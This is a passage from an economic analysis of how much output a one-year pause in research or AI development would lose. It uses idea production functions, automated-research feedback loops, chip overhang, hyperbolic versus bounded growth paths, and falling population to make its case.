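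The comparison also can't measure the loss to science as a whole. Much of what American biochemists missed was work that Germans had already done, so the knowledge existed even if Harvard's library lacked it. Physics also went through the quantum revolution in the same decade. During a year's pause in AI research, no one anywhere would make that year's discoveries, but people could still read existing work. The boycott more closely resembles a slowdown in which companies or countries also stop sharing results, and it suggests that the secrecy might then do more harm than the pause itself.

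### Work that governments and companies put aside

A more recent slowdown gives a rough idea of whether research resumes where it stopped. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding of human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines, and Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. In the meantime, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, foreign laboratories continued their work, and in 2006 researchers in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. When full federal funding returned, American scientists could start from well beyond where they had been in 2001.

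Nuclear power is a counterexample. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the late 1970s. When construction resumed in earnest in the 2010s, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were finished years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. This was partly because the design was new, but builders and suppliers were also out of practice. The equation for ideas leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes that knowledge, once gained, stays available. Many of the people who know how to do the work retire during a thirty-year gap, but few do in a single year, so Vogtle is stronger evidence about the risks of long pauses than of short ones.

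### Nobody to copy

Nearly all these cases are imperfect evidence about a worldwide delay, because the country or field that fell behind could learn from others that had kept going.

Suppose φ is 1, so that a year of missed research is a permanent loss for the world. One country stops its research for a year and falls 2% behind. It then resumes research at its earlier pace and each year adopts a tenth of the foreign ideas it is missing, which closes half the gap in about seven years. An economist who studied only that country would wrongly conclude that such losses are temporary for the world as well.

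Japan industrialised quickly by copying technology from abroad. It largely isolated itself for more than two centuries from the 1630s, then in the 1870s opened up to trade and subsidised imports of Western technology. Davis and Weinstein date the start of its industrial revolution to this period, and by the 1920s industrialisation was well under way. Japan could move so quickly because other countries had spent those centuries developing the technology. On a smaller scale, Iaria and colleagues cite work by Moser and Voena, who found that American inventors patented more in the 1930s after the United States had forced the licensing of German patents.

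In *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, Jones and Olken (2007) found that almost all countries except the very richest have had both growth miracles and growth failures. One plausible reason the richest have no miracles is that they have few foreign technologies left to adopt. A world that had delayed AI would also have no economy more advanced than its own to learn from.

The same point weakens the pessimistic evidence. Countries that stayed poorer after a financial crisis could also have copied ideas from abroad, so a shortage of ideas probably didn't hold them back. Neither their losses nor Japan's recovery shows whether φ is 1 or lower.

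The United States after the Great Depression is a closer example of a leading economy recovering on its own. Output per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, yet within a few decades it was back near its earlier long-run path. But American companies kept running laboratories through the 1930s, so the country had few missing years of research to make up. The recovery came mostly from idle factories and unemployed workers producing again.

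## When AI does the research

So far, the delayed world has caught up because human research effort grows on its own clock, even during a pause.

Increasing the number of AI researchers takes chips, electricity and software, and the supply of these depends on the economy's existing output and knowledge rather than on the passage of time. A pause in AI progress may therefore also stop the number of AI researchers from growing.

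### A loop without a calendar

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Suppose an algorithm that is twice as efficient supports twice as many researchers. Research effort is then proportional to the stock of ideas, *A*, and the idea production function becomes

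$$\text{new ideas per year} = c\,A^{\phi+\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = c\,A^{\phi+\lambda-1},$$

where *c* is a constant. If φ + λ is below 1, growth slows as ideas accumulate. If it equals 1, growth stays exponential. If it is above 1, growth is hyperbolic: it speeds up as the stock of ideas rises, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date unless some limit intervenes.

The two best-known estimates of φ implied similar recoveries from a pause in human research, but they imply opposite outcomes when AI does the research. If λ is 1, the estimate for the whole American economy (φ of about −2) makes λ + φ about −1, so growth would die out. The estimate for computer chips (φ of about 0.8) makes it about 1.8, so growth would explode.

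The new equation depends only on *A*, not on the date or the population. If everything stops for a year, *A* does not change, so the economy then follows its original path one year late, whatever the value of φ. The easy discoveries are still there after the pause, but the number of researchers has not grown in the meantime.

The table shows how far output falls short after a one-year freeze, assuming that ideas were growing at 10% a year when the freeze began and that output is proportional to ideas.

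| Years since the freeze began | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 9.5% | 17.4% |
| 15 | 5.6% | 9.5% | 30.6% |

In every cell, the delayed world is exactly one year behind. The percentages differ because a year of growth adds more when growth is speeding up than when it is slowing. By year fifteen, ideas in the undelayed world are growing at under 6% a year in the first column and 40% in the last.

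Past growth rates give a rough test of which column applies. The ratio of growth in ideas to growth in research effort, λ/(1 − φ), is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. So if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the loop should explode once AI takes over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software probably has improved faster than research effort has grown. For the American economy as a whole, the ratio is about a third.

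### Machines that also make goods

AI that could do research could presumably do much other work too, which adds a second loop. Suppose output is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha},$$

where *K* is capital, including chips and robots, *L* is human labour, and α is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over more of the work. Suppose too that the economy spends fixed shares of its output on new capital and on research. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also have a share of output pay for research, though they let that share rise over time.

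A 1% rise in the stock of ideas now raises output by more than 1%, because the extra output pays for extra capital, which raises output again. The total rise is 1/(1 − α) per cent, or 1.67% when α is 0.4, the value Korinek and colleagues use for today's economy. Research budgets also rise by 1.67%, which at a ratio of one third eventually adds another 0.56% to the stock of ideas. This is less than the initial 1%, so each round is smaller than the last and growth gradually stops unless the population grows.

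If α rises to 0.75, the same 1% of new ideas raises output by 4%, and the larger research budget adds another 1.33% to the stock of ideas. Each round is now bigger than the last. In general, growth is hyperbolic if

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}+\alpha>1.$$

Even if ideas are as hard to find as the American data suggest, growth would explode once machines' share passed about two thirds. If machines did everything, α would be 1 and capital could grow exponentially without any new ideas. Any steady improvement in ideas would make it grow faster.

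*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a richer version in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks elsewhere produces infinite growth within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* separates three loops within AI and estimates the chance that each would keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. These odds are informed guesses, but their ranking matters for a pause because a ban on training new models would directly stop the software loop, which has the lowest odds, while existing models could go on helping to design and make chips.

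In an economy like this, a one-year pause in research delays growth by a full year only if capital stops accumulating too. If investment continues during the pause, research resumes with a larger budget than before and makes up part of the lost time.

### Tasks that stay slow

The usual objection to explosive growth is that production needs many different things, and the slowest to improve limits overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

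The same applies to research. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of thinking and 20 hours of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes 20 hours, so research goes five times faster and further improvements in thinking don't help. The sum φ + λ may be above 1 at the start of such a process and well below 1 at the end. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect temporary "growth spurts" for this reason. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can double its speed only once.

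The simple loop also assumes that more AI researchers can make up for worse ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this assumption is strange.

In the 2026 paper's example, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, which adds AI researchers much as population growth adds people, from capability, which widens the range of research tasks AI can do. If efficiency rises while capability stalls, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and their numbers grow no faster than before.

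How much bottlenecks slow growth depends on how soon AI removes them. In the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers, growth rises to 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

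*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do any work, given enough computing power, or *compute*. Growth depends on what Restrepo calls bottleneck work, but it can continue without accessory work, such as performing arts or fine dining. If some bottleneck tasks kept expanding while others were left to a fixed number of people, the economy would become increasingly unbalanced, so it eventually automates all of them. From then on, output grows as fast as compute.

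If AI does the science as well, output grows at 1 + 1/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of compute. With φ at −2, compute growing at 10% a year would make output grow at about 13%. But growth does not explode, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given instead of having higher output fund more compute.

Restrepo doesn't discuss pauses, but his equations imply that an outside factor again sets the pace of research, with compute replacing people. If AI arrives a year late but compute keeps growing in the meantime, the delayed world ends up with as much compute as it would have had without the delay, and its output catches up. If chip production also stops for a year, output stays a year behind.

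### Chips that pile up during a pause

If chips, power stations and data centres keep accumulating while companies can't train new models, AI research restarts with far more computing power than it had before. People who worry about pauses call this build-up an *overhang*.

The effect could be large, because the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that rate, it grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose AI does all the research, effort depends on the number of chips and the quality of the algorithms, and λ is 1. The stock of ideas then depends on the total chip time ever used for research, whatever the value of φ. A year's pause removes one year's chip time from that total, but the years after it contribute far more.

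| When a discovery would have come, counted from the start of the pause | Delay if λ = 1 | Delay if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 years | 19 days | 2.6 months |

On these assumptions, a one-year pause would barely affect anything three years away. But if investors held back and the stock of chips only doubled during the pause, instead of more than tripling, AI research would stay about five months behind in the long run. If the stock didn't grow at all, it would stay a full year behind.

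So the size of the overhang depends on whether companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use for training. There are reasons to think many would, since they could still use the chips to run existing models for customers. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build. A company that paused for a year would therefore probably finish the sites it had already started. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so a dip in sales wouldn't immediately stop construction.

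Dependence on investors could also have the opposite effect, because investors are paying for future models, which a pause makes less certain. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor obstacles to releasing models will slow revenue and further expansion. They also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Political pressure strong enough to pause training might well stop some construction too.

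The effect of a pause also depends on what it bans. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. A ban on only the largest training runs could therefore let most research continue, and companies would restart with better algorithms as well as more chips. Banning experiments too would stop much more of that research.

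This evidence is all indirect, but it suggests that a pause only on training is unlikely to cause a full year's lag. Some overhang is probable, though not the nearly complete recovery in the table, which assumes that chip purchases don't slow at all.

With a large overhang, a pause loses little output, but the restart is abrupt. With 3.3 times as many chips, AI research would resume at several times its earlier speed. In Restrepo's model, when compute is plentiful and technology is the only constraint, each advance displaces workers as soon as it arrives, and wages can drop suddenly. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a pause in order to have more time to prepare.

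### How much growth a delay would postpone

The output at stake also depends on how fast the economy would have grown with AI, and forecasts differ enormously. At the low end, Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

In a paper published by Anthropic's research institute, Korinek and colleagues work through three scenarios to 2030 without saying how likely each is. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. The corresponding figures are 12% and 8.3% in the substantial scenario, and 30% and 32.4% in the extreme one.

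Nearly all of this comes from automating existing work. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, and the rise in research effort by that date would eventually add about 10%. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. It also leaves out advances in robotics.

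Epoch AI's GATE model predicts much faster growth, mainly because an economy can add AI workers much faster than human ones. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of them. Potlogea and Ho then add several obstacles to the model, including cautious investors and workers who can't change jobs, and still get 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks.

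The GATE paper doesn't take its model's numbers literally. The default settings predict 23% growth in 2027, which the paper considers extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the size of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. It seems more likely that the model leaves out something important than that investors are missing an extraordinary opportunity, since GATE doesn't model how slowly businesses adopt new technology or the robots that physical work would need.

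Economists expect much less. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American growth of about 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario where AI outperforms all humans at many tasks by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial work, the median forecast was 3.5%. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. They were very unsure, with 80% ranges for growth in 2050 running from 1% to 7%.

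The table shows what each estimate implies if AI's effects start a year late and nothing else changes. It assumes growth of 2% without AI, except in the survey row, which uses the economists' own 2.5%.

| Estimate | Effect of AI | Output lost through a year's delay | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 2% more output after ten years | Under 0.2% | Closes in the eleventh year |
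| Economists' rapid-progress forecast | Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% | 1% | Lasts, as a lag of about three months |
| Modest scenario | Growth of 2.4% by 2030 | 0.4% in 2030 | Closes once automation levels off |
| Substantial scenario | Growth of 5.4% by 2030 | 3.3% in 2030 | Closes once automation levels off |
| Extreme scenario | Growth of 15.4% by 2030 | 12.5% in 2030 | Closes once automation levels off |
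| GATE, with 30% of tasks automated | Growth of 20% | About 16% | Lasts if the build-up of chips is also a year late |
| Fully automated software research | Infinite growth within six years | Rises every year | Widens until some limit intervenes |

In the extreme scenario, a year's delay greatly reduces output in 2030, but the same tasks can be automated a year later, so a high forecast for 2030 doesn't by itself imply a lasting loss. Under the economists' forecast, the loss is much smaller but lasts as long as the higher growth does.

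The economists' 3.5% growth forecast seems low for the world they were asked to imagine. In the substantial scenario, growth passes 5% when AI does only 12% of tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few years of rapid automation can raise growth well above its average over decades. But machines probably couldn't take over nearly all industrial work without a long period of unusually fast growth. Some of the economists expected war, unrest or a mass exit from work to offset the gains, which would explain a low forecast even if AI itself were no less productive.

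### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure directly whether AI research already sustains itself, which none of these forecasts shows. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing.

Their test multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), which they put at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the improvement in AI models from better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests. The third is how much one extra point on the index raises research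 effort. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise effort by at least 15%.

To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product a little under 0.6.

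A loop of that strength still amplifies progress. If an outside change, such as more staff, adds 1% to research effort, the extra ideas eventually bring the total gain to more than 2%. But the loop can't sustain growth without more people and chips. Both have been growing quickly, and if they kept growing during a pause, AI research would make up much of the lost progress.

The 9% estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, and engineers' work is only part of research. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding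 had grown 100-fold in six months. If this is making total research effort grow faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, which evaluates AI models. They add that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The paper also finds that the feedback has been getting stronger.

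Even a self-sustaining loop might not raise economic growth much at first. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving as much at messier work. In that case, a pause would delay a burst of progress in software and mathematics, and the rest of the economy would lose much less.

The amount of output a pause loses may therefore depend on when it happens. If the loop is as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, AI research still relies on growing numbers of people and chips, so it could recover much of a lost year. If the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself and output pays for most of its chips, a year's pause that also stops investment would delay the whole path by nearly a year.

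## Delay as a time shift of a bounded or hyperbolic path

Suppose a delay pushes back the whole growth path, so that the world reaches every level of output *D* years late. The resulting loss of output depends on the shape of the path.

At any date, the delayed world is behind by the output the undelayed world has gained in its latest *D* years. As a percentage, this gap stays the same when growth is steady, widens when growth speeds up, and narrows only when growth slows.

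### The loss below a ceiling

Now suppose output starts at a floor, rises and eventually levels off at a ceiling. A delay freezes it at the floor for *D* years, after which it follows its original path. The total output lost, added up over all years without discounting, is

$$D \times (\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}).$$

The shape of the climb makes no difference. The delayed world lives through the same years as the undelayed one, in the same order, but with *D* extra years at the floor inserted at the start. By any fixed date in the far future, it has therefore had *D* fewer years at the ceiling. In symbols, if *y*(*t*) is output, $y_0$ is the floor, $\bar{y}$ is the ceiling and *T* is a date long after output has levelled off, the loss is

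$$\int_0^T y\,dt-\left[D\,y_0+\int_0^{T-D} y\,dt\right]=\int_{T-D}^{T} y\,dt-D\,y_0=D\,(\bar{y}-y_0).$$

Ord reaches the same result for the value of humanity's future by dividing the area under the curve into three pieces. Both arguments assume that the date of humanity's end is fixed. If the end also came *D* years later, the delayed world would still get the years at the ceiling that it otherwise loses.

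The proof is even simpler for a path that only rises. A delay of *D* years means the world goes without each extra unit of output for *D* years. If output rises from 1 to 100 and the delay is one year, the world goes without each of the 99 extra units for one year.

The shape of the path does determine when the loss occurs. An economy that grows at 2% a year takes 230 years to get from 1 to 100. A one-year freeze at the start loses 99 units in total, but less than one unit in the first 26 years. A path that accelerates sharply can lose all 99 within those 26 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss is worth 1.8 units today on the slow path and 48 on the accelerating path in the next example.

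### A path that heads for infinity

A simple hyperbolic path is

$$y(t)=\frac{1}{1-0.04\,t}.$$

Suppose output starts at 1 and initially grows at 4% a year, and that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Without a limit, output would become infinite at year 25. In the delayed case, output stays at 1 for the first year and then follows the same path a year late. Output cannot exceed 100 in either case.

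| Year | Output without delay | Output after a one-year freeze | Gap | Total lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.2 | 17% | 3.6 |
| 24 | 25 | 12.5 | 50% | 16 |
| 24.75 | 100 | 20 | 80% | 39 |
| 26 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 99 |

Until output reaches the ceiling, the gap depends only on how many years remain before the undelayed path would reach infinity. If *r* years remain, the delayed path would take *r* + 1 years, and the gap is 1/(*r* + 1). The gap is 1/6 when *r* = 5 and 1/2 when *r* = 1.

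At year 20, the freeze appears to have reduced output only slightly. Just before year 25 the loss appears disastrous, but from about year 26 there is no noticeable difference in output. About 60 of the 99 units of lost output fall in the single year when the undelayed path has reached the ceiling and the delayed path is still climbing.

Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 raises the loss from 99 units to 999, even though the undelayed world reaches the higher ceiling less than three months after the lower one. So on a hyperbolic path, the total loss depends almost entirely on the ceiling, which is much harder to estimate than next year's growth.

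Without a ceiling, the comparison breaks down at year 25, when one world has 25 units of output and the other has infinite output, which shouldn't be taken literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how random the date of such an explosion would be, uses earlier estimates for AI software by Chan and colleagues. If fully automated research starts at a pace equivalent to doubling software quality every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity in under 17 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where their model stops working, not as a forecast.

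The equation leaves out the time it takes to put improvements into use. Li and colleagues show that in their model any fixed lag, however short, prevents output from ever reaching infinity. A worked example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), shows why. Each generation reinvests its output in labour, capital, skills and technology, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36. One more step by the same rule gives 1,764. Output soon becomes enormous, but each step takes a generation, so it never becomes infinite.

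Even with a fixed lag, however, the gap widens as growth accelerates. If this economy froze for one generation at the start, it would be 75% behind the undelayed path after the first generation, 89% behind after the second and 98% behind after the third. The delayed economy can catch up only if output reaches a ceiling or the acceleration ends in some other way.

Forecasts of the percentage gap in a particular year also deserve little trust. Li and colleagues find that when discoveries arrive at random, uncertainty about the time left before the explosion shrinks only in proportion to the expected time left, even for someone who knows every parameter. In the table, a four-year error in the date changes the gap from 17% to 50%. The one-year lag and the total loss are the same whenever the explosion comes.

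### Growth that continues and growth that levels off

The next table compares the hyperbolic path with two others. The first grows at 10% a year forever. The second is S-shaped. It also starts growing at about 10% a year, but growth slows as output approaches a ceiling of 100. All three start at 1 and freeze for the first year.

| Year | Gap with endless 10% growth | Gap with S-shaped growth | Gap with hyperbolic growth and a ceiling |
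|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.3% | 6% |
| 24 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 50% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Total lost | No limit | 99 | 99 |

The first two columns would be hard to tell apart for the first 25 years. The economy with endless growth has lost 99 units by year 47 and goes on losing more every year. The S-shaped economy takes longer to lose 99 units and then stops losing anything noticeable. Early growth data therefore can't show whether a delay causes a permanent proportional loss.

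Some growth paths fall between bounded and hyperbolic. Ord suggests that physical limits might make humanity's resources grow with the cube of time as people spread through space. A one-year delay would then leave the delayed world 0.3% behind after a thousand years and 0.0003% behind after a million. The percentage shrinks towards zero, but the amount missing each year keeps growing because there is no ceiling.

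Output could also rise and then fall. When Roodman adds natural resources to his model, the boom uses them up and output collapses. If output ended where it began, a delay that moved both boom and bust would lose nothing overall, because the same good years would come slightly later. In Ord's framework, if the decline instead followed its own schedule, as it would if the stars were burning out, the delayed world would lose a year at the peak.

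### Whether the lost year matters in the long run

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that general progress has little effect on very long-run outcomes, because he thinks material progress must plateau long before human society ends. He agrees that faster progress would be hugely valuable to people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred.

He borrows an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth continues at a hundredth of its current rate for a hundredth of the Sun's remaining life. If the current rate is 2%, output would grow by a factor of more than 10^4000, and our galaxy contains only about 10^68 atoms.

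Christiano argues that once quality of life has levelled off, an earlier start no longer makes anyone better off. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He concludes that which kinds of progress come first matters more than how fast progress goes overall.

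Ord answers that a one-year delay can still matter a great deal if the plateau is high. Christiano is right that people living on the plateau are no worse off, but the delay replaces a year at the final level with a year at today's level, and the final level could be vastly better. Ord notes that the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets, so a civilisation that spread across even a few of them could be far larger than ours.

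But the loss doesn't grow with the length of the plateau. In the hyperbolic example, it is 99 units whether the plateau lasts a thousand years or a billion. Over a million-year plateau, the world produces about 100 million units, so a year's delay loses about a millionth of the total. A change that affected every year of the plateau would matter far more.

Ord's argument about the size of the loss is stronger than Christiano's, since a millionth of an enormous future may still be more than everything people produce this century. But Ord's arithmetic supports Christiano's ranking, because the longer the plateau lasts, the less a year's delay matters compared with anything that changes how good the plateau is or whether humanity reaches it.

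A year at the ceiling produces 99 times as much output as a year at the floor, but it may not benefit people 99 times as much, because those who are already rich may gain little from more output.

### Hyperbolic curves and what happened to them

People have been fitting hyperbolic curves to human history for decades. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a hyperbola closely matched estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve reached infinity in 2026, and they chose the exact day, Friday 13 November, as a joke.

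Population growth then slowed, from a peak of 2.1% a year in 1968 to half that by 2020, according to Roodman. A more recent study, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), finds that a hyperbola fits population from 1700 to 2000, though not over all of human history, and that this hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030. But such a hyperbola would have been growing at more than 3% a year by 2000, a rate world population never reached. Total population can stay close to a hyperbola for some time after its growth rate falls below the hyperbola's.

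Roodman instead fitted world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using a model that allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars. The model fits well, with most of the actual figures falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Tom Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of world growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

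The model does worse on recent history. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts from earlier data, and it has grown more slowly than predicted since 1990. Roodman's simple curve towards 2047 implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019, but world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is under 4% a year.

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, and the list shows growth accelerating until the 1970s. The first doubling after year 0 took 1,000 years. Later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. If output had followed the same path one year later, it would have been 0.07% lower in the year 500, 4.5% lower around 1970 and 3.4% lower around 1990.

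In *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander dates the change to about 1960. For most of history, more output meant more people, whose ideas raised output further. Alexander argues that this loop broke when richer families began having fewer children than they could afford. A commenter objected that his graph measures time backwards from 2020, and that the break would largely disappear if it measured from 2050 or 2100. The criticism of the graph is fair, but Alexander replied by pointing to a version by Christiano that uses the level of output instead of the date and shows the same slowdown.

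Davidson's explanation is similar. He favours growth models in which ideas get harder to find, so growth accelerates only if higher output raises the population. These models can explain both the long acceleration and its end. Growth could also accelerate again in these models if machines took over the role that extra people used to play.

The new version of Roodman's study, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), still gives a median date of 2047. He contrasts this with the reasonable expectation, based on slowing population growth and poorer countries catching up, that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He also argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

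That justifies taking a hyperbolic path seriously, but it is weak support for the 2047 date. The early data are rough estimates, and the most recent and reliable figures fit worst. Whether AI restarts the acceleration depends on the strength of its own feedback loops, which can't be estimated from twelve thousand years of farming and industry.

An acceleration can also end well before any physical ceiling, as the last one did. Suppose the loop in the hyperbolic example breaks when output reaches 5, and growth falls back to 2%. The gap is 17% at year 20, when the undelayed world reaches that level, and falls to 2% a year later, when the delayed world does.

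### What has to wait

A pure time shift assumes that everything waits together, whereas chips or trained researchers might go on accumulating during a delay to AI.

Even ordinary growth during the wait greatly reduces the loss. Suppose that in the hyperbolic example the world grows by 2% during the lost year instead of standing still, and that the acceleration then depends only on how much the world produces. The undelayed path takes about half a year to grow by the same 2%, so the delayed path lags by that half year instead of a full one. The total loss falls from 99 units to about 50.

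A time shift also assumes that nothing is used up during the wait and that both worlds reach the same ceiling. Even a small difference in the ceiling would eventually outweigh the delay. If a one-year delay also lowered the ceiling from 100 to 99, the world would lose one more unit every year, doubling the total loss after 99 years. If the delay instead raised the ceiling to 101, for example because people used the time to make better decisions, the gain would offset the entire loss from the delay in about a century.

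Finally, treating delay as a time shift assumes that the economy can still accelerate afterward. In the equation, a year's freeze leaves the economy exactly as it was, but in reality people grow older during that year, and in many countries fewer are born to replace them.

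## Falling population and the risk of lasting stagnation

If research effort keeps growing, later researchers eventually make up most of a missed year of research. Research effort has grown for the last two centuries, partly because the population grew every decade, but population growth may end within a lifetime. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that two-thirds of people now live in countries with fewer than two children per two adults. Without immigration, those populations will eventually shrink.

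In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) works out what standard growth models predict if the world's population shrinks permanently. Knowledge and income per person level off while the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result and presents it as a neglected possibility, not a forecast.

### A limited amount of research left

Suppose research effort shrinks at a constant rate *s* from now on. All future research then adds up to 1/*s* years of research at today's effort. If *s* is 1% a year, that is 100 years' worth, however long humanity survives, and researchers will do half of it in about the first 69 years.

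Let *g* be today's growth rate of ideas, and suppose that λ is 1 (no duplicated research). The final stock of ideas, as a multiple of today's, is

$$e^{g/s}\ \text{ if }\phi=1,\qquad \left[1+(1-\phi)\frac{g}{s}\right]^{1/(1-\phi)}\ \text{ if }\phi<1.$$

With φ at 1, *g* at 2% and *s* at 1%, the remaining research adds as much knowledge as a hundred years of 2% growth, and knowledge levels off at about 7.4 times today's level. When φ is below 1, the same research adds less. With *g* and *s* both at 1% and φ at −2, the bracket is 1 + 3 = 4. Its cube root is about 1.6, so knowledge levels off at about 1.6 times today's level.

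| Growth of ideas today | Yearly fall in research effort | Final level if φ = 1 | Final level if φ = 0.5 | Final level if φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 55 times today's | 9 times | 2.4 times |
| 2% | 1% | 7.4 times | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 1% | 2.7 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 2% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

If generations are 30 years apart, a population that shrinks by 1% a year has about 1.5 children per woman, and one that shrinks by 0.5% has about 1.7. In the figures Jones uses, Germany had 1.6 and Japan 1.4.

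Duplication softens the decline a little, and replacing *s* with λ*s* accounts for this. Jones's alternative estimate, with λ at 0.75 and φ at −1, gives a final level 1.9 times today's instead of 1.6 times.

Half of the remaining rise would arrive within 49 years if φ is −2 and within 97 years if φ is 1, with *g* and *s* both at 1%. (Jones's working paper gives much longer half-lives, but they fit a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year.)

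So the disputed value of φ affects how rich people end up, but growth stops either way. It stops because the population keeps shrinking. If the population were small but steady, its income would rise without limit, even with φ below 1.

A shrinking population also changes how an ordinary pause affects output. If all research stops for a year in the example with φ at −2, output is 1% lower at first. The gap then narrows as before, but only to about 0.25%, because the lost year was part of a limited total of research and there is no growing number of researchers to make the loss negligible. With φ at 1, the initial gap never narrows.

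### Jones's trap

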